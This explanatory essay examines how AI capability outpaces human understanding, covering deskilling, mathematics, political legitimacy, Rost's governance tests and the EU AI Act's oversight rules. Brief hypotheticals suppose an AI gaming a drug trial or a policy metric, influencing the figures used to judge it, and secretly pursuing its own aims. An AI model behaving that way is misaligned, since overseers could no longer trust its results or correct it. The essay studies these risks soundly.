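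*Reify This* (Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht, 2026) argues that much of this field rests on reification, the mistake of treating an abstraction as a real thing. It compares this to early intelligence testing. Psychologists such as Charles Spearman used a statistical method to summarise many test scores in a single number, and concluded that one real thing, intelligence, lay behind all the scores. But the same method will produce such a number from almost any data, even a mixture of oak trees, boat speeds, cat whiskers and film reviews. The paper adds that AI laboratories disagree about what a network's "internal representations" are and how to find them.

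This is a fair warning about labels, because activity that increases when a model reads frightening stories may have little to do with fear. But unlike Spearman, these researchers can change the activity and see whether the model's behaviour changes as they predicted. If it does, the activity affects behaviour, though its label may still be wrong. Finding a pattern means little until someone tests it. Schut and colleagues, for example, discarded more than 98% of their candidate concepts.

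Researchers must also be able to recognise what they find. Park gives the example of a small network that learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Researchers who examined its workings found that it turned addition into rotation around a circle, using trigonometry that nobody had taught it. They could see this because they already knew the mathematics. The network's internal numbers might have looked meaningless to someone without that training, or to everyone if it had used a method nobody knew.

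### Skills that fade with use of AI

The gap can also widen because people lose skills. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a study of four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen. From then on, doctors used the AI for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date.

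The researchers wanted to know how well doctors did without AI once they were used to having it. They compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after.

| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without its help | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with its help | 734 | 25.3% |

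The drop from 28.4% to 22.4% is unlikely to be due to chance alone, since the 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had carried out more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They may have got used to waiting for the software to point out growths.

But other things changed at the same time. The centres did 795 examinations in the first three months and 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure, and the study had no comparison with centres that never introduced AI.

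The results of the examinations done with AI are another reason for caution. Randomised trials have generally found that such software helps doctors find more adenomas, yet these doctors found them less often with AI than they had before it was introduced. The difference is small enough to be chance. Fading skill could explain some of it, but so could later patients having fewer growths or the doctors having less time. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, so the study is better evidence that there may be a problem than of how large it is. A stronger study would randomly choose which doctors use AI and later test all of them without it.

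Some skills can be lost without much harm. Few people can work out a square root by hand, and it rarely matters because calculators are reliable. The loss matters most when a person's job is to catch the system's mistakes or take over when it fails. Airline pilots practise flying by hand for this reason, and doctors could likewise do some examinations without AI.

### Who will be able to check?

Park has a similar worry about a whole society. "A proof is a product. Understanding is a capacity", he writes, and the capacity exists only in people who have trained for years. Machines can supply more proofs, but if universities stop training mathematicians, nobody will be able to interpret the proofs or notice when one answers the wrong question. A country can't quickly rebuild that capacity, because experts have to train their successors.

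Park describes a decline that has already begun in the United States. George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026, Harvard cut its doctoral intake by more than half, and Chicago announced a 30% reduction. The Boston Review puts the national loss at 200 mathematics PhDs in a year. Park mainly blames government budgets and university restructuring, so these figures are not good evidence that AI is driving people out. But he thinks the belief that machines can do the work makes such cuts easier to accept.

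Park expects people to reply that students could learn from recordings or AI tutors. He answers that nobody would attempt heart surgery after only watching videos. The comparison fits recordings better than a good AI tutor, which can set problems and respond to a student's mistakes. But the chess experiment supports Park in one respect, since the people who learned from AlphaZero had decades of training. The researchers chose them because they suspected that only experts at the limit of human knowledge could learn AlphaZero's ideas.

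He also argues that checking proofs by computer depends on human mathematicians. When one team asked an automated system to translate the disproof of Erdős's conjecture into Lean, the system lacked some of the necessary number theory and filled the gaps with placeholders that compiled but proved nothing. Another team finished a translation only by assuming the two deepest results. Part of this argument is already out of date, because two months after Park's essay, Anthropic announced its AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. People no longer have to write all the mathematics that a checker needs, but somebody still has to recognise an empty definition or a missing assumption. That may take far fewer people than work in mathematics today, though they would need much the same training.

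Park wants the government to fund pure mathematics and to create public institutions that can examine AI models independently of the companies. Both would take years. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, has taken a quicker step by requiring each paper submitted for its 2027 meeting to come with a video in which an author explains the work. The programme committee explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may still use AI, but nobody may submit more than five papers, and submissions are public and carry their authors' names.

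Having to explain something may help people notice what they don't understand. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then had them write out how each one works. After trying, people rated their understanding lower. An author preparing a video may discover the same kind of gap before a reviewer does.

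A video is weaker evidence for everyone else, because an author can read out a script that an AI system wrote, and viewers can't interrupt with questions. Live questioning would be a better test, but the conference's public list had 1,665 submissions in November, and 15 minutes for each would take more than 400 hours. The two previous meetings drew about 800 submissions each, so the new rules have not kept numbers down. They do exclude any paper with a result that none of its authors can explain, even if a computer has checked every step.

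## If the results are good, does it matter that people cannot follow the reasons?

STOC's rule excludes some papers whose results are certainly true, so it makes sense only if a correct result that nobody can explain lacks something important. Terence Tao tested this idea in *Math 2.0*, a public lecture at Caltech in October 2026, by asking how comfortable people would be taking a cancer treatment that an AI system had produced. In his example, the treatment has a formal certificate of correctness and has passed a phase 3 trial, the large trial that regulators usually require before approving a drug, but no person understands how the system found it.

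Critics replied that a patient with advanced cancer would of course take the cure. In *Verification Is Not Knowledge*, Hullman (2026), a computer scientist at Northwestern University, answers that people who defend understanding lose this argument as soon as they treat understanding as a mental state separate from the cure, because nobody would give up a cure for a mental state. Hullman thinks the real concern is what happens when something goes wrong. If the system had passed the trial by exploiting a weakness in it, nobody could say what the claim of a cure was based on or respond to a challenge.

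Both sides can be right, because the answer depends on what a person has to lose. Suppose a patient has a 5% chance of living two more years without the treatment and, according to the trial, a 40% chance with it. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the system gamed the trial. Even if, in that case, the treatment would kill everyone who took it, she has a 32% chance with it (80% of 40%), so she should take it.

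Now suppose a healthy person can take an AI-designed pill that, according to its trial, cuts the risk of a serious illness from 2% to 1%. If the system gamed this trial, the true risk with the pill is 8%. With the same one in five chance that the system gamed the trial, taking the pill raises the person's overall risk from 2% to 2.4%, so it is better to refuse it.

The cancer patient also benefits if somebody understands her treatment. If her cancer comes back, her doctors will want to know why the treatment stopped working, and they can't learn from the trial what to try next.

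### What understanding is useful for

People who say that understanding matters may mean that it is useful, or that anyone subject to another's power is owed reasons. Better results could weaken the first argument but not necessarily the second, which applies even when every decision turns out well.

Mathematicians have recently argued at length about usefulness. On 11 September 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign that somebody had found a new idea. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the idea, ideally until students could learn it from a textbook.

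In his slides for *Math 2.0*, Tao explains that the number of solved problems was a fairly accurate measure of progress while proofs were scarce, but is less so now that AI has made them abundant. A company can now solve many problems without anyone learning a new method. The medallists also worry about training, because years of work on hard problems taught people to ask new questions as well as to answer old ones.

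Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that usefulness and understanding can't be separated. People who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know, so they can't just ask for an answer and ignore the explanation. For example, the designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State allowed for the steady pressure of the wind, but not for the way wind could make such a light, flexible deck twist. The bridge collapsed in 1940, four months after it opened, and a more accurate answer to the question its designers had asked wouldn't have saved it.

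Some mathematicians disagree with the declaration. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) includes a reply by Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind. He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand. He calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". He notes that finding a ship's longitude was once a great scientific problem, and nobody regrets that satellite navigation now does it for people with no expertise.

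In the other response, Levent Doğan agrees with the medallists about understanding but thinks they missed a chance to criticise their own profession. Universities have long judged mathematicians by how much they publish, and Doğan finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently.

Nguyen is right that a user can rely on a result without understanding it. Mathematicians have proved many theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …", and if the hypothesis is proved, they can drop the "if" without reading the proof. But they can't adapt the proof's methods to another problem until somebody understands them.

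Satellite navigation also supports the medallists' view better than Nguyen's. Drivers can use it without knowing any physics, but its engineers had to correct for an effect predicted by the theory of relativity. The clocks on the satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground. Light travels about 11 kilometres in that time, so the system would soon be useless without the correction. Engineers built it in because physicists had understood the effect. The example suggests that somebody should understand a technology, even if not everyone has to.

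In *Headlines and inside stories* (2026), Schneider, a climate scientist at Caltech, says people need to understand the reasons for a prediction when they have to rely on it before they can check it. An AI weather model can be a black box, because people can compare its forecasts with the weather every day. But a city that builds storm drains now has to rely on a projection of rainfall several decades ahead, and an aircraft's designers have to rely on their calculations before anyone can fly it.

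In such cases, Schneider argues, trust has to come from a chain of reasoning that people can audit from the assumptions to the prediction. They can test each link separately and learn where it stops being valid. A computer model of the air around a wing, for example, rests on known equations and on established theory about the numerical methods that solve them. An audit can still miss a link that nobody thought to include, as the bridge's designers did, but it gives people evidence when they have no results.

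### What people are owed when others govern them

The argument about power applies to decisions that people can't refuse. Suppose a government lets an AI system set the state pension age. Its decisions have worked well so far, but nobody can follow its reasoning. A 64-year-old who has to work two more years might ask what gives the system the right to decide. Four political philosophers would give different answers.

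The best defence of the system draws on the "service conception" of authority, which Joseph Raz proposed in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On this view, an authority is legitimate if its directives help people do what they already have reason to do better than their own judgment would. For example, people have reason to avoid dangerous medicines, and most do this better by relying on a regulator than by studying chemistry. They don't have to understand the regulator's reasoning, so a good record may be enough to make its authority legitimate.

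Even on Raz's view, an authority can be legitimate for some people and subjects but not for others. In some matters, such as whom to marry, deciding for oneself is also more important than deciding well.

David Estlund denies that expertise by itself gives anyone a right to rule. He calls the opposite view the "expert/boss fallacy", and in *Democratic Authority* (2008) his reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know that her neighbour should stop smoking, but that doesn't entitle her to take away his cigarettes. Estlund does think knowledge matters in politics, and part of his case for democracy is that it tends to make better decisions than chance would. But he thinks rulers need a justification that is acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are.

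John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could endorse. On the most basic political questions, he thought officials should give reasons that other citizens can weigh for themselves. Citizens needn't check every calculation, because Rawls let officials rely on uncontroversial scientific methods and findings. A minister could therefore use an AI forecast of how long people will live, and explain in ordinary language why older workers rather than younger taxpayers should bear the cost. But if the system also decided who should bear the cost, by reasoning nobody could follow, citizens would have no reasons to assess.

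Philip Pettit's objection holds even if the system is entirely benevolent. He defines domination as being subject to someone else's unchecked power to interfere, even if they never use it. One of his examples is Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband indulges nearly all her wishes. She is still not free in Pettit's sense, because she can do only what her husband is willing to allow. A system that set pensions wisely would dominate citizens in the same way if they couldn't contest its decisions and reverse them.

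Critics such as Thomas Simpson object that Pettit's definition of domination covers too much. Any large enough group of neighbours could overpower one person, so everyone seems to be dominated all the time. Pettit can answer that laws and customs keep the neighbours in check. That answer is less reassuring when applied to an AI system far more capable than the people who enforce the laws.

A better record strengthens Raz's case for the system but does little to answer the other three philosophers. Their objections don't, however, extend to AI outputs that nobody has to obey, such as a treatment that Tao's patient can refuse or a result about the Riemann hypothesis.

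### Six tests for an AI system in government

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, April 2026) combines several of these ideas into a set of tests. Rost imagines an AI system far more capable than any person or institution, with binding authority over a limited area such as checking treaty compliance. People can override or abolish it, and they must renew its mandate at regular intervals. Rost also assumes that the system tries to do its job, so the tests don't depend on its having bad aims.

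For each test, Rost looks at an existing institution with a modest capability gap and then at the imagined system.

| Test | Existing institution | The imagined AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: does it have a defensible right to decide? | A court that used secret risk scores in sentencing | Fails, and a solution needs new political theory |
| Accountability: does it have to justify itself and face consequences? | Central banks | Fails for now, but technical progress might help |
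| Corrigibility: can people correct it or shut it down? | Dictators in ancient Rome, who served for up to six months | Unsolved, but technical progress might help |
| Non-domination: can people contest its decisions? | The European Commission | Fails, and a solution needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity: does it act only where lower levels of government can't? | National parliaments' right to object to draft EU laws | Fails, but better institutions might help |
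| Resilience: can everything else carry on if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after the 2008 crisis | Fails, but better institutions might help |

Rost calls four of these failures structural because they would remain no matter how engineers built the system. They are the failures of legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience.

When discussing legitimacy, Rost distinguishes reasoning that somebody conceals from reasoning that nobody could follow. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimated whether offenders would commit more crimes. Its developer kept the method as a trade secret, so disclosure would have removed much of the difficulty. The court required warnings about the program's limits, and judges still had to decide for themselves. Disclosure wouldn't help if nobody could follow the reasoning, and a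 judge who can't assess a system's advice may find it hard to do more than repeat it.

Domination by the AI system is also hard to end. If officials dominate people, a country can limit their powers or replace them. But the AI system's power comes from the capability gap itself, which new rules would not close.

Subsidiarity could fail without anyone breaking a rule. If the system handled treaties well, parliaments might vote to give it trade disputes and later energy policy, and each vote would be democratic. A crisis could speed this up. The existing safeguards are weak even between human institutions. Twelve national parliaments objected in 2012 to a draft EU law on the right to strike. The European Commission withdrew the draft, but said its reason was a lack of support among governments and that it did not accept the objection.

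If a government relies on a single AI system, one failure could stop everything the system does. Using several AI systems that check one another would reduce this danger, though less so if they make the same mistakes.

### Why the checks fail together

Most institutions can fail one of the tests of legitimacy, accountability and non-domination and still pass the others. A central bank may explain its reasoning badly, but legislators can question its governor, see whether inflation is near its target and appoint someone else. Rost argues that all three tests depend on people's ability to judge what the institution does. If the capability gap takes away that ability, the institution fails all three.

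A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a government has three ways to catch an abuse of power, and each misses 10% of abuses for reasons that don't affect the other two. All three also miss an abuse whenever experts can't judge what the system did.

| How often experts can't judge the system | Abuses missed by one check | Abuses missed by all three |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of cases | 10.9% | 1.1% |
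| 50% of cases | 55.0% | 50.1% |

Two extra checks catch about nine in ten of the abuses that a single check misses when the knowledge gap is modest, but fewer than one in ten when it is extreme. Adding more committees of the same kind would make almost no difference, while anything that helped experts judge the system would improve every check.

Rost considers the objection that the framework is circular, since tests from democratic theory are bound to fail a ruler that no citizen can understand. Rost replies that the tests give mixed results for existing institutions, which is a fair answer to the charge that they are rigged against everything. But Rost also calls a gap "radical" when overseers can no longer judge a system well enough for the usual checks to work, so a radical gap weakens those checks by definition. The more informative claim is that several apparently separate safeguards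 all depend on overseers' ability to judge the system.

A large gap in ability also doesn't always prevent people from judging a system. A verifier can test some claims by a far more powerful prover, and a short program can check a proof that no mathematician understands. A treaty-monitoring system might find a hidden weapons factory through reasoning nobody can follow, then give inspectors an address to visit. The inspectors could hold the system accountable for that accusation, however clever it was. They would find it much harder to judge a report that a country had no hidden factories. Rost partly accepts this point, suggesting that such a system should work only in areas where people can assess results.

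### When people cannot judge the record

Raz's argument seems the most promising for a capable AI system because it doesn't require anyone to follow the system's reasoning. In Rost's reading, however, it applies only where people can assess the authority's record for themselves.

Authority is hard to base on a record that people can't judge, even if the record is good. If two AI systems gave conflicting orders and each was said to have the better record, citizens who couldn't judge either record would have no basis for deciding which to obey. This counts against the reply, in the spirit of Goldman's reliabilism, that the record only has to be good, whether or not anybody can tell.

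Raz's condition can still be met when the capability gap is very large, if the results are easy to see. Suppose an AI system orders people to leave their homes when it predicts a flood. Residents don't know how it makes its predictions, but they can see whether the river rises, and the orders don't affect the river. After enough floods and false alarms, they will know whether they do better by obeying.

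Economic policy is much harder to judge. Suppose a system's advice adds half a percentage point to a country's average growth, while growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of two points. Even if each year is independent and the government knows what average growth would have been without the advice, it would need about 125 years of results to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level. Few governments would keep the same policy or AI system that long.

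Rost adds two difficulties that more time wouldn't remove. The system's decisions may change the economy so much that no credible comparison remains. The system may also be able to predict and influence the figures people use to judge it. A central bank is easier to assess because other people can measure prices and compare inflation with a public target.

Someone also has to decide whether a measure still captures what people care about. A pension system judged by the share of pensioners above the poverty line can meet its target by moving money from the very poorest to those just below the line. Critics could easily notice this, but a more capable system might find a trick they would miss. Rost thinks that system might then be the only party able to judge whether the measure was still a good one.

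A second AI system could assess the first, but people would then have to judge the second system's record.

Raz's condition therefore fails where people can't judge the results, even if the system is doing well. On Raz's view, a good record with floods gives a system no authority over pensions. A parliament could instead treat the system as an adviser and vote on each proposal, so that the right to decide came from the vote. But a parliament that couldn't judge the proposals and always approved them would have only formal authority, like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed manager.

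### Laws that require oversight and explanation

The EU's AI Act already requires some human understanding of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, policing and decisions about public benefits. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

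Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation in many of these areas. The right applies when a decision based on a high-risk system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she thinks it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must explain the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it.

Most of these rules are not yet in force. The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, 2026), they will now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Article 86 depends on the same classification, so it will probably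 have little effect before December 2027.

EU data-protection law gives people a right to information about the logic of some fully automated decisions. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a customer in Austria who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that a complicated formula isn't an adequate explanation, and that the customer must be able to understand which personal data the company used and how. Explaining how the result would have changed with different data may be enough.

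These laws therefore don't require anyone to follow every step of a system's reasoning. Someone refused a loan can learn that a higher income would have changed the decision, which helps her correct a mistake or challenge an unfair rule, even if nobody understands the whole model. This partly meets Rawls's wish for citizens to have reasons they can assess. But Article 86 covers decisions about particular people, so it probably wouldn't apply if a parliament followed an AI system's advice and raised the pension age for everyone.

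The duty of oversight also depends on overseers being able to do what the law requires. Shaw and Nave's experiments give reason to doubt that they can, since people followed most of a chatbot's wrong answers even to short puzzles. Warning officials against relying too much on AI won't give them the skill to judge its advice.

### Testing whether decision-makers understand

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) proposes testing the people who make safety decisions. It starts from the safety case, a document that argues from evidence that a system is safe enough to use. Writing a good safety case used to show that its authors understood the system. Now an AI can write a coherent one that nobody in the company understands, and pressure to release products quickly leaves less time to examine it.

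Under the proposal, a company would first document the knowledge behind the decision. It would show that its safety argument is logically sound and based on evidence, and it would either show that the argument agrees with outside sources or explain why it doesn't. It would also list its simplifications and show that each is close enough to the truth for the decision at hand. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such simplifications "felicitous falsehoods".

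The person responsible would then claim in writing that she understood enough to decide. The claim would cover the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision, and why the company had framed the decision that way. She would have to explain each of these, reason about it, make predictions, challenge it, and revise her view when the evidence changed. A manager who had only memorised a summary might explain the safety argument well but fail to predict what would happen if one of its assumptions were false.

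Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. They considered the risk that the agent might secretly pursue its own aims. They found that they could apply the method, and it led them to change both the system's design and the safety argument. They also wrote tests for the decision-maker, but nobody has taken them, so it isn't known whether someone could prepare well enough to pass without really understanding.

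The method would at least leave someone answerable when a decision went wrong, which Hullman finds missing from Tao's example. It requires understanding only from the decision-maker, not from everyone affected, so it would do less to satisfy Rawls or Pettit. Decision-makers would also have to write down what they don't understand and whether it matters. That list could be long for a very advanced system, and Barrett and colleagues suggest that knowing one can't understand such a system may itself be useful.
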